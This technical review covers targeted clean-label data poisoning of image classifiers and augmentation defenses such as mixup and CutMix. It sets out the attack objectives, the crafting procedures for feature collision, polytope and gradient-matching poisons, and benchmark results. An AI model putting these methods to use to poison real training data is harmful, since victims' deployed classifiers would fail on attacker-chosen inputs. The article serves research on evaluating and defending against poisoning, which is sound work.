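# Mixup, CutMix and strong data augmentation as defenses against targeted clean-label data poisoning

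## What is a targeted clean-label poison, and what counts as stopping one?

A targeted clean-label poison is a training image that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier trained on it will misclassify one particular test image. It is called "clean-label" because the training image's label still looks right to a person. The attacker does not alter the test image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) named this kind of attack. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) used it against networks trained from random weights on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defense that adds little computation, which is to train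 on combinations of images, as mixup and CutMix do, or on heavily altered copies of them. Practitioners already used such techniques to make classifiers more accurate.

The threat arises because much training data comes from the web, where anyone can post a picture. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can post a poisoned picture of a frog and wait for a data-collecting bot to find it. Whoever labels the picture will call it a frog, so the attacker needs no access to the labeling. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite Carlini and colleagues' demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset still listed.

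### One plane and 500 birds

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark for these attacks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in color and 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each of its ten classes has 5,000 training images.

An attacker might want a trained classifier to label one particular test photograph of a plane as a bird. The photograph is the target image, and bird is the poison class. The attacker alters 500 of the bird images in the training set. Those 500 images, 1% of the training set, are the poison budget. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (three color values per pixel), and the attacker may change each number by at most 16. This limit, about 6% of the full range, is the perturbation bound, written 16/255. Across 500 images, the attacker can still adjust about 1.5 million numbers to change one prediction. Borgnia and colleagues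 tested their defense under the same budget and bound, but with randomly chosen targets and poison classes.

The bound on how much an image can change keeps its label correct. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced an early attack that discouraged large changes without forbidding them, and one of the resulting "clean-label" cat images was unrecognizable. When the changes are subtler, people often miss the poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and unchanged labels.

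### How the victim trains

An image classifier is a function with adjustable weights. It turns an image into one score per class, and the highest score is its answer. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability and close to zero when it gives that label a high one. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step that way:

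$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ for the gradient of the loss. Each step uses a small random batch of training images. Geiping and colleagues used batches of 128 and went through the training set 40 times, which on CIFAR-10 makes about 15,600 steps. With a 1% budget, the average batch contains little more than one poison, and the other images push the weights in directions the attacker did not choose. The plane is not in the training set, so it never enters the loss, and the attacker can change how the model classifies it only through the poisoned bird images.

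A deep network processes an image in layers, and the outputs of the next-to-last layer are called the image's features. ResNet-18, the network used in many of these experiments, produces 512 features per image. The last layer only computes weighted sums of the features, so two images with nearly the same features get nearly the same scores, however different they look to a person. An attacker can exploit this, and how much depends on which layers the victim trains.

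In the transfer setting, the victim takes a pretrained feature extractor, keeps it fixed, and trains only the final linear layer on the poisoned data. Schwarzschild and colleagues used this setting for half of their CIFAR-10 benchmark. They trained the extractor on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and the final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most transfer learning starts from standard public models. An attacker who downloads the same model can calculate in advance where the target and every poison will be in feature space.

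In the from-scratch setting, the victim trains every layer from random weights with the poisons present from the first step, so the poisons help shape the features the network learns. Shafahi and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a small network that started from pretrained weights but had all its layers retrained. When only the last layer was retrained, a poison turned the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average. Retraining every layer hardly moved the boundary, and the early layers instead adjusted to put the poison back among the images of its own class. A success rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the other.

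### The attacker's two-level problem

Call the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let the first $P$ images be the poisons. The attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each poison $x_i$. The target image is $x_t$, the poison class is $y_p$, and $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ is the loss on image $x$ under label $y$ when the classifier has weights $\theta$. In the formulation of Geiping and colleagues, for a single target, the attacker wants to solve

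$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(x_t,y_p;\theta^*(\Delta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\ \text{minimizes}\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{i=P+1}^{N}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

with no pixel value in any $\Delta_i$ larger than the perturbation bound. The first sum runs over the poisons and the second over the images that the attacker leaves alone. In the running example $N$ is 50,000 and $P$ is 500.

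The right-hand part describes the victim, who finds the weights that best fit the training set, including the poisons, under its correct labels. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who looks for perturbations that make those weights give the plane a low loss under the label "bird". The attacker can influence the weights only by changing the training data.

Without the limits, the attacker could simply add the plane itself to the training set with the label "bird", and ordinary training would teach the network that label. Under the limits, nobody can solve the problem directly for a deep network, because that would mean differentiating through an entire training run. Working attacks instead solve a problem that takes less computation. Feature collision and polytope attacks place the poisons close to the target, or around it, in feature space. Gradient matching makes the poisons' training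 gradients point in the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to mislabel the target. The attacker prepares the poisons on a substitute network, so success depends on the victim's network being similar enough.

How much the attacker must leave to chance depends on what they know, and papers differ on this. Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its starting weights, the order of the batches or the random changes that the victim makes to images during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) assumes that the attacker also knows the learning rate, the optimizer and the defense, and in the transfer setting the pretrained weights. The defender does not know which test images are targets, as *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) notes, so they cannot simply check those images.

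### Why test accuracy does not show it

Older poisoning attacks aimed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defenses. A victim who measures accuracy will notice that drop. Backdoor attacks are harder to notice because the network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. The poisoned data teaches the network to react to the trigger, and the attacker later adds it to any image they want misclassified. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. These attacks require the attacker to be able to alter what the system sees after deployment.

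A targeted poison needs no trigger and does no general damage. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) defines the attack by those two properties, along with the bounded perturbation and the unchanged labels. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) also separates it from attacks that modify test data. Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against both backdoors and targeted poisons, but only their results for targeted poisons apply to the plane.

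Test accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so misclassifying one plane lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, much less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Han and colleagues trained undefended networks on 20 datasets, each with 500 gradient-matching poisons whose perturbations were bounded by 16/255. The attack succeeded in 19 of the 20 trials (95%). Average accuracy was 94.86%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, or eight test images. Stronger poisons were no easier to detect from test accuracy. As the bound rose from 8/255 to 22/255, the attack's success rate rose from 75% to 100%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.86% and 94.91%.

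Shafahi and colleagues found similar results in the transfer setting with a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They attacked 1,099 test images separately, using one poison for each, and succeeded every time. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2%, and never by more than 0.4%. Geiping and colleagues imagine a luggage scanner trained on poisoned data that passes validation and works properly in service, but fails on the attacker's own suitcase.

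### Measuring an attack and a defense

An attack is usually measured by its poison success rate, the share of independent trials in which the trained model assigns the target image to the poison class. In each trial, the experimenter picks a target and a poison class, prepares the poisons, trains a victim model and checks its prediction for the target. The attack fails if the model predicts any class other than the poison class, even if that prediction is wrong, such as labeling a plane as a ship. Geiping and colleagues use this measure and add that the network usually stops giving the target its true label before it starts predicting the poison class. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the defended model classifies the target correctly.

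Each trial involves training a network, which takes a lot of computation, so experiments include few trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 per experiment, and Borgnia and colleagues ran 20. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an attack that works half the time, that is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 11 with 20, so modest differences between two defenses can easily be noise.

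An attack's measured success also depends on which targets are chosen. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 planes in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They used each of the nine other classes as the poison class and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An experimenter who happened to choose planes that are hard to attack would see a weak attack, or credit a defense with stopping it.

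A clean model sometimes already assigns a target to the poison class, and an evaluation that doesn't check for this counts an ordinary mistake as a success for the attacker. In a larger experiment covering all ten classes, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and poison class for this reason. The share would be lower for images drawn at random, because half of the targets in that experiment were images that clean networks classify least reliably.

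A defense has to be judged on clean accuracy as well as the attack's success rate. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images after training with the defense. A network that guessed at random among the ten classes would classify the plane as a bird only one time in ten, but it would be useless. Han and colleagues want a defense to make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to what clean training data would have given, and discard few training images. They note that these goals conflict, since a defender can defeat almost any poison by discarding most of the data. Mixing discards no images, but it may lower accuracy.

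Both numbers are hard to interpret without a control, which is the same network trained in the same way on the same poisons but without the defense. Borgnia and colleagues trained their control with random horizontal flips and random crops, which are standard in most image training. Using a control without them would overstate mixup's effect, because the measured difference would include any protection that came from the flips and crops.

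An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the victim's defense. Borgnia and colleagues built one against mixup by also using mixup to train the substitute network that the attacker uses to make the poisons. A defense that works only against attackers who don't know about it offers little security once it becomes common practice.

Does mixing, judged this way, lower poison success enough to justify the lost accuracy, even when the attacker expects it? Were the attacks strong to begin with? If a small, ordinary change to the victim's training would have ruined the poisons anyway, a drop in their success under mixup is weak evidence that mixup is a good defense.

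## How do feature-collision, polytope and gradient-matching poisons work?

Feature collision, polytope attacks and gradient matching each replace the attacker's two-level problem with an easier one. All three are still used to test defenses, including one by Han and colleagues in 2026. The attacker's objective determines what they must know about the victim and which changes to the victim's training can make the poisons fail.

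### Feature collision

The attacker starts with a clean photograph of a bird, called the base image $x_b$. They want a poison that looks like this photograph but has the features of the target plane. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features that the network computes for image $x$. Shafahi and colleagues find the poison $x_p$ by solving

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

Lowering the squared feature distance $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2$ moves the poison toward the plane in feature space. Penalizing the squared image distance $\|x-x_b\|^2$ keeps its pixels close to the bird photograph, so that a person will still label it a bird, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Both distances can be small at once because small pixel changes can move a deep network's features a long way. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and a step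 that moves the image partway back to the photograph. In a variant, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the image penalty with a perturbation bound of 2/255, and the attack on their dog-and-fish classifier still succeeded every time.

A made-up example with two features shows how such a poison changes the decision. Suppose the victim trains only the last layer, and training finds the straight boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Adding the poison moves that boundary from the line where the first feature equals zero to the line where the two features sum to zero. In both cases, a positive score means "bird".

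| Image | Features | Score without the poison (first feature) | Score with the poison (sum of features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two training planes | (−2, 0) and (−2, −1) | −2 and −2 | −2 and −3 |
| Two training birds | (2, 0) and (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Poison, labeled "bird" | (−1, 3) | −1 | 2 |
| Target plane, not in the training set | (−1.2, 2.8) | −1.2 | 1.6 |

The poison is labeled "bird", but the clean boundary puts it on the plane side, so its training loss is high. Training lowers that loss by rotating the boundary 45 degrees, which puts the poison 1.4 units inside the bird region. The target is only 0.28 units from the poison, so it must be in the bird region too, and no training image counteracts this.

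This works only if the last layer can fit the poison. If ordinary training planes surrounded the target in the example, no straight line could separate the poison from them. Real feature spaces have far more dimensions, which makes separation easier. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues advise attackers to choose targets that lie far from the rest of their class, because the boundary can move there without misclassifying many other images.

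The attacker needs the victim's exact feature extractor, including its weights, but doesn't need to see the training data. The extractor must stay fixed, since retraining every layer undoes the collision. To make the attack work despite retraining, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into about 50 different base images before optimizing them. The network then could not easily separate the poisons from the target, and retraining moved the target's features in among those of the poison class. But a 30% blend can change a pixel value by up to 76, far beyond the bound of 16 in the running example.

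### Convex Polytope

Two networks trained on the same images arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that collides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's network could try to make the poisons collide with the target in many substitute networks at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found this requirement too strict, because matching hundreds or thousands of features in every network left visible traces of the target in the poisons. When they altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one of the hooks.

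Their Convex Polytope attack has a looser requirement. The poisons need not be near the target, as long as the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. All the points that such averages can reach form the poisons' convex polytope, which for two poisons is the line segment between them and for three is a triangle. With $k$ poisons and $m$ substitute networks, the attacker solves

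$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}\quad\text{with}\quad c^{(i)}_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=1}^{k}c^{(i)}_j=1$$

and with every poison $x_j$ inside the perturbation bound. Here $\phi^{(i)}$ is the feature extractor of substitute network $i$, and $c^{(i)}_j$ is the weight of poison $j$ in that network. The weights may differ between networks, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one network from dominating the sum.

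Why should surrounding the target be enough? A linear layer gives class $q$ the score $w_q\cdot\phi(x)+b_q$, so the lead of "bird" over class $q$ on image $x$ is

$$s_q(x)=(w_{\text{bird}}-w_q)\cdot\phi(x)+(b_{\text{bird}}-b_q)$$

If the layer labels every poison "bird", this lead is positive for each of them and for every other class $q$. The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, and the weights add up to one, so its lead is the same weighted average of the poisons' leads:

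$$s_q(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,s_q(x_j)>0$$

An average of positive numbers is positive, so the layer must label the target "bird" as well. If two poisons have leads of 0.5 and 1.5 and the target is halfway between them, the target's lead is 1. In the two-feature example, the target is the midpoint of poisons at (1, 4) and (−3.4, 1.6), although each poison is 2.5 units from the target, about nine times as far as the collision poison.

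Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse. If the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "bird" and the target something else. That classifier's boundary passes between the target and the nearest point of the polytope.

The guarantee holds only if the victim's last layer labels all the poisons "bird" and the target lies inside the polytope in the victim's feature space. The attacker controls neither condition. Zhu and colleagues made the first likely by assuming that the victim trains the last layer until it overfits. Their victims trained on 500 images, including five poisons with perturbations bounded by 25.5/255. For the second condition, they used 18 substitute networks of six architectures, trained on data like the victim's. They also left dropout on while making the poisons. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, so each optimization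 step used a slightly different network.

When the victim retrained all the layers, poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then built polytopes in several layers at once, which raised the success rate considerably.

### Centering the target: Bullseye Polytope

The Convex Polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, and then there is nothing left to optimize. The target therefore tends to stay close to the edge, where a small difference between the substitutes and the victim's network can put it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed every weight at $1/k$ instead of searching for the best ones:

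$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

This objective reaches zero only when the target is at the poisons' center. Equal weights require only the average of the poisons to match the target, whereas feature collision requires every poison to match it. Zhu and colleagues' description of feature collision as the equal-weights case of their own attack is therefore not quite right.

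Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights to test whether centering matters or fixing the weights helps only by making the optimization easier. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially against architectures missing from the attacker's substitutes, which supports their explanation that centering helps. Skipping the search for weights also saves computation. 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope.

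The attack also requires the victim's network to classify the poisons as the attacker expects, and centering does not help with this. In tests with five poisons, the victims' networks put only 84% of the poisons in the poison class. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the victim's data included clean images of the target's true class that lay close to the target. These images kept the target in its true class and sometimes caused the network to put a few of the poisons there too. Adding poisons helped because they could then outnumber these images.

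The attack also relies on knowing what data the victim's feature extractor was trained on. When the substitutes shared no training images with the extractor, centering made almost no difference, and both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

*DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that mixing easily disrupts feature-collision poisons, because the attacker makes each one independently, and that Convex Polytope poisons are harder to disrupt, because they surround the target as a group in feature space.

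### Looking ahead: MetaPoison

When the victim trains a model from scratch, the attacker has no finished feature space in which to place the poisons. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) instead solves a shortened version of the two-level problem. The attack simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures the attacker's loss on the target, and works backward through both steps to find how each poison pixel should change.

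Poisons made on a single network at one stage of training worked only for that network at that stage. Huang and colleagues therefore made theirs on 24 networks at different stages, and restarted each network from new random weights when its training ended. Theirs was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. The poisons did not collide with the target in feature space, so they worked by some other mechanism.

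Geiping and colleagues put the method's computation at nearly 9,000 passes through the training set, and estimated that using it to poison ImageNet would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Gradient matching poisoned ImageNet in under four hours.

### Gradient matching

The gradient that would train the network to label the plane "bird" is

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta)$$

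The poisons' combined gradient is

$$g_P=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta)$$

and Geiping and colleagues choose the perturbations $\Delta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The objective does not depend on the gradients' lengths, because these change greatly during training and no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout.

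A training step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the whole training loss. For a small step, the attacker's loss, whose gradient is $g_t$, changes by about $-\alpha\langle g_t,g\rangle$, so it falls whenever the angle between $g_t$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees. In a network with two weights, a step size of 0.1, $g_t=(2,1)$ and a poison gradient of $(1,1)$, the inner product is 3, so the poison lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.3. If the clean images contribute $(-1,0.5)$, their inner product with $g_t$ is −1.5, so they raise the attacker's loss by about 0.15. The attacker's loss still falls by about 0.15 overall, even though the victim is only trying to fit correctly labeled images.

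Larger steps can overshoot. Write $\gamma$ for the angle between $g_t$ and $g$, and let $L$ bound how fast $g_t$ can change as the weights move. In their proof, Geiping and colleagues use the inequality

$$\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta-\alpha g)\ \le\ \ell(x_t,y_p;\theta)-\alpha\,\|g_t\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma+\alpha^2L\,\|g\|^2$$

The attacker's loss is sure to fall if $\cos\gamma$ is positive and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\|g_t\|\cos\gamma/(L\|g\|)$. If the cosine also stays above a fixed positive value for the rest of training, the weights approach a point where $g_t$ is zero and further small steps barely change the attacker's loss.

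The theorem does not prove that the attack works, because it needs the whole training gradient to stay aligned at all the weights the victim passes through. The attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, at the weights of one network already trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues tested whether the alignment carries over by measuring it while training a ResNet-18. With the poisons present, the average cosine similarity stayed positive throughout training. Without them, it became negative after an early phase, which means that ordinary training was working against the attacker.

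The attacker adds random perturbations to images from the poison class and optimizes the perturbations over 250 steps, projecting them back within the allowed bound after each step. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the set of perturbations with the lowest $\mathcal B$. This requires the poison images and one trained network, but not the rest of the training set.

Feature collision turns out to be closely related. For the usual classification loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights $w_q$ is

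$$\nabla_{w_q}\ell(x,y)=(p_q-\mathbf 1[q=y])\,\phi(x)$$

where $p_q$ is the probability that the network gives class $q$, and $\mathbf 1[q=y]$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. An image affects this gradient only through its features, since they also determine the probabilities. A bird image with exactly the plane's features therefore has the same last-layer gradient as the plane itself labeled "bird". When the victim trains only that layer, a perfect collision is also a perfect gradient match. When the victim trains every layer, the gradients of all the other weights matter too, and gradient matching includes them.

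Geiping and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting the other attacks' objectives into their own procedure and training ResNet-18 victims from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 3.75% for the Bullseye objective and 1.25% for feature collision.

### What the attacker prepares for

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can predict a poison's effect more easily when the victim's training is simple. The attacks differ in how much of that training they assume is known and how much random variation they prepare the poisons for.

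| Attack | What the attacker needs | Layers the victim trains | Variation simulated while making the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | The victim's exact feature extractor | The last; all, if the poisons carry watermarks | None |
| Convex Polytope | Data similar to the extractor's training data | The last; all, with polytopes at several depths | Different networks, dropout |
| Bullseye Polytope | The extractor's training data | The last; all, with centering at several depths | Different networks, dropout |
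| MetaPoison | The training set | All, from random weights | Different starting weights and stages of training |
| Gradient matching | The victim's architecture and one trained network | All, from random weights | Random flips and crops |

Only gradient matching includes standard augmentation by default. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original experiments and found that the feature-collision and Convex Polytope papers didn't use it to craft the poisons or to train the victim. Both papers also used networks trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, rather than gradient descent with momentum, which is more common for image classifiers. Huang and colleagues normally left flips and crops out of MetaPoison too, though its success fell only somewhat when the victim used them.

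A flip or a crop shifts a perturbation to different pixels, so the network may compute quite different features and gradients from it. Geiping and colleagues therefore applied a new random shift, and sometimes a flip, to every poison at each of the 250 optimization steps. They backpropagated through these changes to update the original pixels, so the final perturbation had to work across many shifted and flipped versions. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without these random changes succeeded every time against victim models trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against those trained with flips and crops. Adding the changes raised the success rate against models trained with flips and crops to 91.25%.

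## How easily do these attacks fail when no special defense is used?

Most image training uses flips and crops for reasons unrelated to security, but they defeat most gradient-matching poisons crafted without flips and crops in mind. To measure how much such choices matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original tests of several older attacks, including feature collision and Convex Polytope, and then changed one setting at a time.

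They ran 100 trials for each of these changes. In each trial they randomly drew one of ten pretrained copies of the victim's network, a target image, a poison class and the images to poison. The original experiments had used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for Convex Polytope, always with the same pretrained networks and mostly with one pair of classes. Going back to those pairs lowered the success rate from 92% to 80% for feature collision (planes misclassified as frogs) and from 88% to 83% for Convex Polytope (frogs misclassified as ships). So the original choice of classes had not made the attacks look stronger.

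### Changing one setting at a time

In the feature-collision baseline, the attacker makes 50 watermarked poisons using a variant of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image network. This network is already trained on CIFAR-10, and the victim trains all its layers for 20 more epochs (passes through the training set) on the same data plus the poisons. In the Convex Polytope baseline, the attacker makes five poisons under a bound of 25.5/255, and the victim trains only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images. Both attackers have an exact copy of the pretrained network. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that neither case is real transfer learning, because the network was trained on the same dataset before the poisons were added.

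| Setting changed | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92% | 88% |
| Standard augmentation and normalization, with Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Standard augmentation and normalization, with gradient descent and momentum | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (same as baseline) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
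| Architecture the attacker did not prepare for | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right at test time | 7% | 40% |

The standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, so most of these drops are far too large to be noise. Convex Polytope's drop from 88% to 80% under the tighter bound is an exception.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation (flips and crops) and normalization (rescaling the pixel values) to the pretraining of the victim's network. The attacker still had a copy of that network, but the network itself had become harder to attack. Training with flips and crops teaches a network to compute similar features for slightly different versions of an image, which probably makes those features harder to change with small pixel changes. The AlexNet variant's test accuracy also rose from 74% to 82% with Adam and to 86% with gradient descent and momentum, so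 a typical target may lie deeper inside its own class. The experiment does not separate these two explanations or, in the feature-collision case, the effect of augmentation from that of normalization.

**Optimizer.** Feature collision did about as well with or without Adam, since the difference between 42% and 51% is within noise. Convex Polytope did much worse without Adam, though the paper's text gives its success rate as 19.09% and the appendix gives 12%. The appendix figure is more credible because 100 trials can only produce whole percentages. It is also unclear which stage of training the change of optimizer affected, because the paper's list of pretrained CIFAR-10 networks contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues also found Convex Polytope sensitive to the optimizer and the amount of training data. To get a working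 attack to defend against, they trained the last layer with Adam for only ten epochs, on top of an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100. The attack then succeeded 90% of the time.

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' test, feature collision almost never worked when ResNet-18 replaced AlexNet. The victim retrained every layer, which can undo a collision. The same objective can still work against a ResNet-18 whose feature extractor stays fixed. It succeeded in all 20 of Geiping and colleagues' trials with that setup, although they also allowed 500 poisons instead of 50.

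The feature-collision baseline depends on a watermark, which is a faint copy of the target in each poison. A perturbation bound of 8 leaves very little of the watermark, and without it the attack has little chance of working when every layer is retrained. Convex Polytope needs no watermark when the feature extractor is fixed. The attacker then knows exactly how the network will turn each pixel change into features, so much smaller changes are enough to surround the target in feature space.

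**Pretraining data.** Convex Polytope succeeded every time against a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, perhaps because that network had never been trained to separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Planes and birds may lie closer together in its feature space, leaving the poisons less distance to cover. Feature collision succeeded 16% of the time, up from 4% against the other ResNet-18 victims. Its higher rate of 92% was against AlexNet, so the difference between 92% and 16% can't be attributed to the pretraining data alone.

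**Unfamiliar architecture.** In this test, the victim used a different network from the one on which the attacker made the poisons. For feature collision, the attacker used AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18. For Convex Polytope, the attacker used ResNet-18 and the victim used MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The target's position relative to the poisons can be quite different in the victim's feature space. The test is harsh on Convex Polytope because Schwarzschild and colleagues made the poisons on only one network, whereas its inventors used 18.

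**Flipped target.** An attacker who wants a system to misclassify a real object cannot know exactly which photograph of it the system will see. CIFAR-10 has no second photographs of its objects, so Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image. The baseline networks had not trained on flipped images and could give the flipped target rather different features from the original. Feature Collision places its poisons close to one point in feature space, and the flipped target's features were usually not near it. Convex Polytope's poisons surround a region, which may be why the flipped target was still classified as the poisons' class 40% of the time.

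An attacker can also prepare for this kind of variation. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) modified gradient matching so that it matches the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction. On a dataset of objects photographed with different backgrounds and lighting, the attack succeeded 54.92% of the time, compared with 0% without poisoning.

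### What an attacker recovers by preparing

In most of these tests the attacker had a copy of the victim's pretrained network, so a mismatch between networks cannot explain most of the failures. But the attacks' inventors had designed them for training without flips and crops. Geiping and colleagues tested versions of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope adapted to the standard training procedure. They applied random flips and crops at every optimization step, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16/255. The victims trained with flips, crops and gradient descent with momentum. Both attacks succeeded in all 20 trials when the victim trained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 80% of the time when the victim retrained all the layers at a low learning rate.

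Geiping and colleagues call this transfer setup arguably easier to attack than a transfer to a new dataset, because the extractor has already learned features for the same classes. They chose it as a worst case for testing defenses. Even so, the results show that flips, crops and gradient descent with momentum do not reliably protect a victim when the attacker prepares for them.

The attacks also succeed less often when the victim uses an architecture that the attacker did not use to make the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker poison 250 of 2,500 training images, an extreme budget that covered the entire poison class. Feature-collision poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 93% of the time against victims using that network but 17% of the time against other architectures. When the attacker used several architectures to make the poisons, success against other architectures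 rose to 69%, while success against the ResNet-18 fell to 79%. The same change raised Convex Polytope's success against other architectures from 5% to 37%.

### The same 1% in a larger training set

Papers usually state the poison budget as a percentage of the training set, which suggests that 5 poisons among 500 images are as hard to resist as 500 among 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set, first in each attack's original setup and then in a common setup designed for their benchmark.

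| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision, original setup | Convex Polytope, original setup | Feature collision, common setup | Convex Polytope, common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 2% | 19% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% | 22% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% | 23% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

In the original setups, feature collision became stronger as the training set grew, while Convex Polytope became much weaker. At 20,000 images, both succeeded 76% of the time. An experimenter could therefore make either attack rank first by choosing the size of the training set, without changing the budget.

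Convex Polytope probably declined because it depends on the victim's last layer fitting the poisons. With 512 features, that layer can fit almost any labels on 500 images but not on 50,000, so a few poisons may end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A larger training set also contains more clean planes that resemble the target and keep it in its own class. In the common setup, neither attack followed a steady trend, though Convex Polytope again did worst on the largest training sets.

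To poison 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, which is 10% of one class, an attacker would need to control about as many image search results for that class as the leading source does. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted where the first 100 results came from. The most common source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). In a dataset with 1,000 classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the dataset.

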